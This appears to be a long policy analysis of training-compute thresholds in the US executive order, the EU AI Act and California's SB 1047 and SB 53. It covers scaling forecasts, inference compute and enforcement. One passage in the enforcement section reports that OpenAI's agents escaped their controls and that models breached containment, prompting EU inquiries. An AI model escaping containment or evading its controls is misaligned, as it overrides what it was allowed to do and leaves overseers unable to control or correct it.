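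Hooker's main evidence was that small models were catching up with larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and Aya 23 8B, from her own organisation, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She attributed this to better data, better training methods, and techniques that use more computation when a model answers.

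These comparisons are a weaker argument against a compute threshold than they look, because they count parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute as training one with 180 billion if the smaller model gets about 22 times as many tokens. Developers had been moving towards smaller models and more text since Chinchilla, so the gap in compute was often narrower than the gap in size. The comparisons also mix models from different years and developers. They show that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model than it used to, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that a developer with the latest methods gains nothing from using more compute.

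Better methods make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. One estimate is that they have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, matching a 10²⁶-operation model from October 2023 would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations three years later, and a threshold still set at 10²⁶ would not cover the new model. Heim and Koessler reply that this does not necessarily mean the threshold should be lowered, because society may have learned to cope with that level of ability by then and a lower threshold would cover many more small developers. They wanted officials to review the threshold at least every few months, and the order gave the Commerce Department the power to change it.

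Hooker's other major argument was that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She cited work by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues on why benchmark scores are so hard to forecast, and concluded that no one could know whether 10²⁶ was the right threshold. If it was too high, she wrote, it would be "decorative". Defenders of the threshold cite the same uncertainty as a reason to examine any model larger than those before it.

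Both sides are partly right. Unpredictability is a good reason to examine unusually large models, so it does not discredit the compute filter. But it also means that no scaling result can justify setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations rather than 5 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁶. The only defence of the exact number is that it was above the training compute of every model already tested, and that defence no longer holds once several models have exceeded the threshold and turned out to be safe.

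Hooker also pointed out that the order did not specify how to count operations, which left loopholes. Heim and Koessler agree that there was no standard method, and recommend counting only the main training run. They think the details matter little when compute grows fourfold a year. That is true for a filter in general, but the details do matter to a company that plans to train its next model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and has to decide whether its preliminary experiments count.

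The proposed remedies differ less than the rhetoric suggests. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler also discuss tying the threshold automatically to the largest model so far and combining compute with other measures. Under Hooker's percentile, however, a developer planning a model in January could not know where that year's threshold would fall, and so could no longer calculate its legal position before training.

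Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar case to policymakers. It adds that risk depends on how people deploy a model and how much effort its developer puts into safety, and that a count of operations measures neither. Heim and Koessler agree, and say that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

### Maths, cancer and operations per second

For most of 2024, the 10²⁶ threshold mattered more as a symbol than as a rule. Clark (2024) wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that an American developer who passed it would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". California legislators put the same figure in a bill, which brought it to venture capitalists' attention.

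The order did not limit how much compute a company could use. A company training a model above the threshold had to tell the government how it protected the model and what its safety tests had found, and could then continue. On a podcast that summer, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained of limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if a model had to exceed the threshold to "cure cancer".

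Horowitz had better grounds for doubting that only a handful of big companies would ever build such models. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so smaller firms can gradually afford to train models above a fixed threshold. His cancer example also illustrates a real limitation, since only tests, and not a count of operations, can distinguish a model that is good at medicine from one that is good at making weapons.

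His remarks reached a wide audience through an Associated Press story of September 2024, which ABC News published online as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*. In it, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called the number "sort of the best thing we have". Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said the metric had emerged in good faith but was already growing obsolete, because developers were doing more with less compute and some widely used products would escape scrutiny.

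But the story got the unit wrong. It described the threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations per second, or 100 septillion calculations "each second". The order's figure is the total for the whole of training, however long that takes. A computer that performed 10²⁶ operations per second would be a million times faster than the order's threshold for computing clusters and would need about 320 billion A100 chips.

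It is easy to confuse a total number of operations with a rate, because "FLOPs" can be the plural of FLOP while "FLOPS" usually means FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler avoid the problem by writing "FLOP" for totals. The UK government made a similar mistake in a footnote to its Bletchley discussion paper. Specialists make it too. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that compute thresholds are often measured in operations per second.

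The wrong unit in the AP story doesn't affect the arguments of the people quoted there, because none of them relied on it. But it would have misled readers about what the government was regulating, and they couldn't have used it to compare the threshold with GPT-4 or work out what reaching it would cost.

### Revocation, and the first model over the line

The Commerce Department began turning the order into permanent rules. In January 2024 it proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. On 11 September 2024 it proposed the main reporting rule for developers, covering their training plans, red-team results and safety measures. Both were still proposals when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, along with many others. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had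 done under Biden's order and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, about four weeks after the revocation. That was nine months later than the six-month doubling implied, but Grok 3 used several times the threshold, which put it roughly back on the trend. Compute grows in jumps rather than along the smooth fitted curve because companies build one large model at a time, and each can use many times the compute of the last.

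The official's forecast was therefore about right, although the threshold was no longer in force by the time a model above it became public. The order may still have had some effect in private, because its reporting duty covered planned models. xAI must have been planning Grok 3, and was probably training it, while the order was in force. According to the AP story from September 2024, companies had likely started building models of this size and were supposed to be telling the government.

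There is no sign that evidence about scaling led to the revocation. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is an objection to regulation rather than to compute as a measure. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump linked his policy to American leadership and "dominance across many domains". Outside critics also raised legal objections. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, questioned Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, an objection that would apply equally to a threshold based on tests.

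The order already allowed Commerce to raise or lower the threshold or replace it with another measure, so an administration persuaded by Hooker could have done any of these. Trump instead revoked the order, which removed the reporting duty altogether. The revocation did not discredit the threshold among researchers. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* still described 10²⁶ as a standard for additional scrutiny.

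Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a different measure to identify dangerous models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the decision depends on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. Developers can volunteer a model for assessment during development and give the government access to it if it qualifies.

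Such tests measure the danger much more directly than a count of operations does, as both Hooker and her opponents would expect. But a voluntary scheme will miss any developer who doesn't take part, and a classified threshold is hard for outsiders to check. The drafters of the 2023 order never explained their threshold, but they published it, so a developer could tell before training whether it had to report, and Epoch AI could estimate from outside who had exceeded it.

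## The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union agreed on its own compute threshold, which is still law, within weeks of Biden's order. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Like Biden's order, the Act requires companies above the threshold to report on their models, but it also requires them to test the models and reduce the risks.

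### How the number triggers duties

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, training compute matters only as evidence of what a model can do. A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tools can establish this directly. But if total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has such capabilities, without requiring anyone to measure them first.

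A model below the threshold can still fall under the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may designate any model it finds equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, which doesn't require reopening the whole law.

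Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, justifies using compute on the grounds that it was one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities when the Act took effect. The recital counts the computation used in every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, but not the computation the model later uses to answer its users.

The legal definition refers to the "most advanced" models, a standard that rises as models improve, so a model that qualified in 2023 may no longer do so in 2026. The compute threshold, however, stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. Most of the dispute over Article 51 comes from this mismatch.

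Providers, the companies that put models on the market, must evaluate models with systemic risk, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists these duties, but describes the models as having "very advanced computing capabilities", which confuses the computing used to train a model with the model's capabilities.

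A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The regulator has nothing to test at that stage, so the paper suggests a second notice after training and a third when the model is final. Four outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Two of them, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, had already written influential work on compute.

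### Where 10²⁵ came from

The published texts do not explain why lawmakers set the threshold at 10²⁵. The recital gives reasons only for using compute as the measure. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they posed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, the Parliament and the Council of member states added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The two institutions reached their final agreement in December 2023. An earlier draft of the clause, the EU AI Act's *Article 52a*, already contains 10²⁵ and has almost the same wording as the final version.

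The threshold's intended scope is known mainly from later accounts. Erben and colleagues wrote that the negotiators had "likely" wanted to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. They inferred this more than a year later, although the Joint Research Centre had given scientific support throughout the legislative process.

The estimates of training compute fit this explanation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵. Only four models had passed 10²⁵ by the end of that year. The European threshold was therefore just below the compute used for the best models of the day, while the American one was just above it. The European threshold covered those models immediately, but it also covers every competitor that later catches up with them.

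### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many competitors that would be. They first projected the total compute the world would use for AI. Historical data implied growth of 6.3x a year, and another forecaster's analysis of chip supply and spending implied 3.4x. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1x a year.

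Next they assumed that 40% of this compute would train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the assumptions each time. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold and the range that contained 90% of the results.

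| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The total number of models above the threshold rises faster each year because the largest model moves further above it. In Kumar and Manning's data, the models in each tenfold band of training compute together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below, so each band contains roughly the same number of models. Their forecast puts about 15 new models a year in the top band. If the largest model uses ten times the threshold compute, about 15 new models a year will exceed the threshold, and if it uses a thousand times, about 45 will. If the largest model's compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 0.6 of a band, which adds about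 nine models to the annual number. The forecast's medians are close to this, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that the real counts always fell within their ranges. This was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years, though they called the result considerable evidence for the forecast. The test on 2024 was somewhat harder, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of that year's largest model. The method gave a median of 23, and Epoch AI counted 24.

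Epoch AI's count of models above the threshold reached 30 in April 2025, after six new models in two months. At that pace, the count would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast range. Only two of the 30 had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

These are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Some models are available only in China, and image generators may not count as general-purpose, but companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own. The medians are probably too low because the database includes only notable models.

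### A threshold tied to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold set relative to the largest model instead of at a fixed amount of compute. It would cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The median forecast was 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the range for a single year was as wide as 7 to 35. Because the median showed no upward trend, a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for the workload.

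This rule would also fit the Act's definition, since "most advanced" is a relative term. When xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have risen to 5 × 10²⁵, and newly released models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4 would have fallen below it.

But the models that a moving threshold exempts would be no safer than before. If some ability becomes dangerous at a particular level, a moving threshold eventually exempts models that have it. A single company could also free its competitors from the rules by training one enormous model. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend among leading models instead, which would reduce this problem. Kumar and Manning's version would fix the threshold for three months at a time, so a long training run might still start above the threshold and finish below it, or the other way round.

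### Compute spent on answers

Another weakness of any training-compute threshold is that a model can often do better on a hard problem by using more computation to answer, for example by reasoning at length before it replies. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could let a model below a threshold perform as well as one above it.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew on earlier research on the trade-off between the two kinds of compute. It suggests that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, the main phase of training. His rule of thumb takes a value in between:

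effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. Replacing 0.7 with the lowest value in the research gives 10²⁶, and the highest gives 10²⁸. All of these results are above the EU threshold. Under Ord's rule, the model would need about 27 times its normal inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

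The rule comes from a trade-off that Ord says holds "on the current margins", so applying it over four orders of magnitude is itself an extrapolation. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, and Ord doubted that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times more. But developers were quickly raising this limit, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest in tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and in work that takes people a long time.

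Cost is another limit, because the user pays for the extra compute with every answer. Improving a model's performance this way for millions of customers is expensive, but an attacker might need only a few good answers.

Ord wrote after reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. Frontier training compute has kept growing since then, but his objection to thresholds does not depend on that growth stopping, since developers can increase both training and inference compute.

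Ord found no simple fix. If the threshold included inference compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how the model was used, so the same model could be above the line for one customer and below it for another. He considered a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but thought it would make the rules more complicated and less clear. Under the Act, the Commission could instead designate such a model individually, but only if it noticed the model and could demonstrate its capabilities.

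Developers can also use inference during training, and the recital's broad definition helps regulators count that compute. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce the answers of another. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, searched through thousands of continuations in Go, and its network then learned to predict the result of the search directly. The improved network played better without searching and could guide a better search in the next round. If regulators count the computation spent on the search, the FLOP total still reflects the effort behind the model. But Erben and colleagues name distillation and model merging among the techniques that complicate counting compute. If a small company trains a model on a large model's answers, it isn't clear how much of the large model's compute should count.

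DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the phase after the main training run, to improve the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues wrote that they would probably not have anticipated such a shift toward post-training a year earlier. Gains from post-training weaken the link between total FLOP and ability. Erben and colleagues also note that leading companies have generally put the savings from better methods into larger models. More efficient training therefore matters most for developers behind the frontier, whose models may reach the abilities of 2023's leaders without crossing the threshold set in 2023.

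### The dispute over raising the threshold

Article 51 names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might require changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as in the American debate, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then cross the threshold with unremarkable models. Erben and colleagues add that regulators can examine only a limited number of models, which is another reason to raise it.

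There was also political pressure to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so the proposal would presumably have made that easier.

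Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They thought the existing threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year to consider how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how much algorithms have improved. They also wrote that 10²⁵ might be reasonable if the EU wanted broader coverage. They had no evidence that danger begins at 10²⁶, so their case for the higher number depends mainly on how many models officials can examine.

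Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, would delay the growth in the number of models above it by two years. About 23 models had exceeded 10²⁵ by the end of 2024, and about 24 would exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2026. Later counts are also similar two years apart, with 45 models above 10²⁵ in 2025 and 47 above 10²⁶ in 2027, then 77 above 10²⁵ in 2026 and 81 above 10²⁶ in 2028. After the two-year delay, the Commission would have to raise the threshold again, unless it had adopted a moving threshold.

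The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. By February 2026, an internal document had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the Commission's list of priorities, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis' summary of that report, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and notes that the demoted items might still go ahead that year. If they do not, the Commission will have less guidance for designating dangerous models below the threshold, a power it would rely on more if the threshold were raised.

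Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold. Experts and national governments had urged it to act, and tens of models looked likely to exceed the existing one in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi called the question an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

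The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed many other provisions, but it did not amend Article 51, which contains the compute threshold. The Commission had said in 2025 that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. It can change the number through a delegated act alone, but there is no sign that it has adopted one. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's November meeting, covers enforcement and several kinds of risk but does not mention the threshold.

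### Enforcement with the 2023 number

The duties for systemic-risk models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, The Next Web, 2026). Until the Commission changes the threshold, these powers also cover providers whose models only match the scale of the leading models of 2023.

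Smaller firms have the most to lose from this. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 implies about $7 million for 10²⁵, and by 2026 the price had perhaps halved. A start-up could cross the threshold for a few million dollars and face a maximum fine several times what it spent on compute.

The Commission's resources are limited too. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 fell under the Act, there would be about two models for each member of staff. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, there would be three staff for every two models. The Omnibus requires the EU to give its AI Office adequate resources but does not specify a number of staff.

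So far, incidents have guided enforcement more than FLOP counts have. After OpenAI's agents escaped their controls, a Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews described the matter in a headline as the law's first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Both companies build some of the world's largest models, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have covered them as well.

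The Commission also depends on providers to report their compute honestly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter asking the EU to develop the capacity to check these reports. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a compute estimate based on chips and training time with one based on model size and data, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The second check would catch some false reports, but it would also flag honest developers who had distilled a larger model or found a better way to train.

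## Bills and findings in California, New York and Congress

American bills often open with legislative findings, where lawmakers state the facts they say they are acting on. Findings impose no duties, but they record what the drafters believed about the future of AI and where that belief came from. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Congress introduced at least six bills on advanced AI. Four of them used the threshold from Biden's executive order, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models to cover. The research curves appear mainly in accompanying documents, such as committee analyses and an expert report, and hardly at all in the bills themselves.

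### Wiener's case for 10²⁶

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. Only one of the bill's four findings concerns danger. According to that finding, future AI without proper human control may "have the potential to be used to create novel threats", including weapons of mass destruction. The finding gives no date, probability or source. It would be true if there were any chance of such threats, so it is almost impossible to refute, and it cannot justify applying the law at 10²⁶ operations in particular.

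Wiener explained the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a statement printed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April. He wrote that the average performance of AI models is "predictably related" to their training compute, while performance on any one task tends to rise less predictably. He said that the largest models so far had used about 10²⁵ FLOP. Safety tests suggested to him that these models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might. He concluded that it was prudent to test models above the threshold before release.

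This is one of the more accurate uses of scaling research by a legislator. Wiener distinguished average performance from performance on particular tasks, and he treated the unpredictability as a reason to test rather than to forecast a danger. His mention of "warning signs" is the weakest part, because he did not name a test, and the RAND and OpenAI studies published that January had found that AI models gave no significant help with planning biological attacks.

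He also overestimated the distance to the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra had already used about half of 10²⁶ operations. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also overestimates the distance, describing the threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers close a tenfold gap in 17 months but a twofold gap in five. xAI released a model above the threshold eight months after the analysis.

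The Senate Judiciary Committee added a broader extrapolation, quoting a Center for a New American Security report: "current trends point to a future of vastly more powerful AI systems". The quoted passage gives no growth rate or date. It acknowledges that specific abilities are hard to predict, and argues that lawmakers who wait for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year. The coalition also argued that, by equating a model's size with its risk, the bill would burden responsible developers of large models and miss small malicious ones.

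### The clause that tracked performance

An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024", as measured by common benchmarks. This addressed the criticism that the bill would become obsolete, because it would still apply as methods improved and developers needed less compute for the same performance.

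The clause was hard to use because the model in the comparison did not exist. Nobody had released a model of that size by the end of 2024. A developer would have had to estimate how such a model would score on benchmarks, then predict its own model's scores before training it. Researchers can make such predictions for some benchmarks but not others. The Senate committee also thought the clause unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

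Critics worried that the clause might, over time, cover smaller models with similar general ability, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Wiener removed the clause and added a condition to the compute threshold: the compute used to train a model must also have cost more than $100 million. The commentary *SB 1047 Is Weakened* called this the big change that "severely weakens" the bill.

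The two conditions seemed almost the same at the time, when 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, according to the law firm Foley (2024). But the cost condition and the discarded clause would have moved the effective threshold in opposite directions. The table assumes that better methods are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, that the price of compute halves every two years, and that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million in 2024, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate.

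| Year | Compute needed to match a 10²⁶ model from 2024 | Compute that costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The performance clause allowed for improving training methods but not for cheaper chips. By 2030 it would have applied to models trained with less compute than Chinchilla, at a cost of perhaps $35,000. The critics were right to worry, although nobody knows whether methods will keep improving at that rate. The version of the bill with the cost condition allowed only for cheaper chips, so by 2030 it would have exempted a model trained with ten times the original compute threshold, however dangerous.

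### The power to change the number

The Assembly committee saw that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations might prove too high or too low. As data and model designs improved, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day cause great harm. Alternatively, models trained with 10²⁶ might turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously if other models were being trained with 10²⁹.

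It expressed even less confidence in the threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would become responsible for it only after using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the compute needed to train a covered model. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The comparison suggests that nobody had evidence for the threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold was wrong, because a change in behaviour need not be a dangerous ability.

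The committee therefore proposed letting a state body reset both compute thresholds from 2027, in line with the scientific literature and accepted standards. In the California Legislature's final version, the Government Operations Agency would reset them each year with the approval of a new board, and the old figures would stay in force until it acted. The agency could not change the $100 million condition, so the Legislature would have to pass another law if training with 10²⁶ operations became both cheap and dangerous.

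The bill passed at the end of August 2024. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. These duties were much heavier than the reporting Biden had ordered, but the ban on release depended on the risk that developers found in their models, and compute determined only which developers had to make that assessment.

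### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting.

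Newsom's claim about smaller models is also a forecast, and he gave no evidence for it. Some evidence exists, such as the drug-design program that proposed thousands of toxic molecules using very little compute. But that evidence supports covering more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. Legal Dive reported Wiener's reply that companies building a powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi responded to the point about high-risk settings. He argued that once a dangerous system exists, the state has no way to enforce limits on what people do with it, let alone on what the system itself does.

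Newsom also rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wanted a better extrapolation, whereas Wiener had argued for testing because no extrapolation could rule out danger. Requiring the analysis first has a drawback, since the bill's tests would have produced some of the data for it. Still, Newsom had a reasonable case that duties this heavy needed more support than unnamed warning signs.

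### The expert report on thresholds

Newsom asked the academic leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to advise the state. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill.

The group reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the group reported partial evidence for all three without projecting a single trajectory. Since the veto, developers had also begun to get large gains from inference compute, and a curve of training compute does not show those gains.

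Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on developers' statements about their own products for their view of the near future. OpenAI had stated that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected "current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue". Test results supported this, including one in which its o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But the state had wanted an independent view of AI's trajectory, and part of what it received was a company's forecast.

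The group defended prediction in general, writing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The principle is sound, but the example fits AI poorly because physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, while no comparable theory connects a model's training compute to the harm it will do.

Its advice on thresholds is more useful. It compared four things that a law could measure:

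- the developer, for instance by its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, including compute
- the model's results on tests
- the model's effects, for instance by its number of users

Lawmakers should start with the measure closest to the law's purpose, then ask when it can be measured, how difficult that is and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute has the advantage that it can be measured early. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to the purpose of a safety law, but people disagree about which tests to trust.

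Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute may work best as a first filter and that lawmakers should not rely on it alone. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the threshold or replace the metric entirely. They warned against ordinary measures of company size, which could miss a small but influential developer such as DeepSeek and include a large firm in another industry that was only trying out AI.

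### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The bill, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which settles some of the doubts Hooker had raised about how to count operations under Biden's order.

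The Legislature dropped the $100 million cost condition and imposed the heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version had set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The revenue test partly conflicts with the expert group's warning about company size, since a small firm can build a dangerous model. Smaller developers above the compute threshold still have some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents and publishing basic information about each model.

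Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a model. But the law does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and it does not forbid them to release a risky one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a way to build the evidence needed for future regulation. Such a law needs a much weaker premise than SB 1047 did, namely that the largest models might be dangerous and that the public knows too little about them.

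The findings are correspondingly careful, referring to "concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They cite the California report and testimony from legislative hearings as reflecting advances in what models can do. This evidence is indirect, but readers can look up the report and follow its references, which they could not do with the finding in SB 1047.

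The Legislature also adopted Newsom's main objection as a finding, stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The threshold is harder to change than it would have been under SB 1047. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can update them. At the rates used in the table above, 10²⁶ operations cost about $35 million in 2026. As compute keeps getting cheaper, the threshold will cover more of a large company's ordinary models.

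The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53 and listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among its opponents.

### New York follows California

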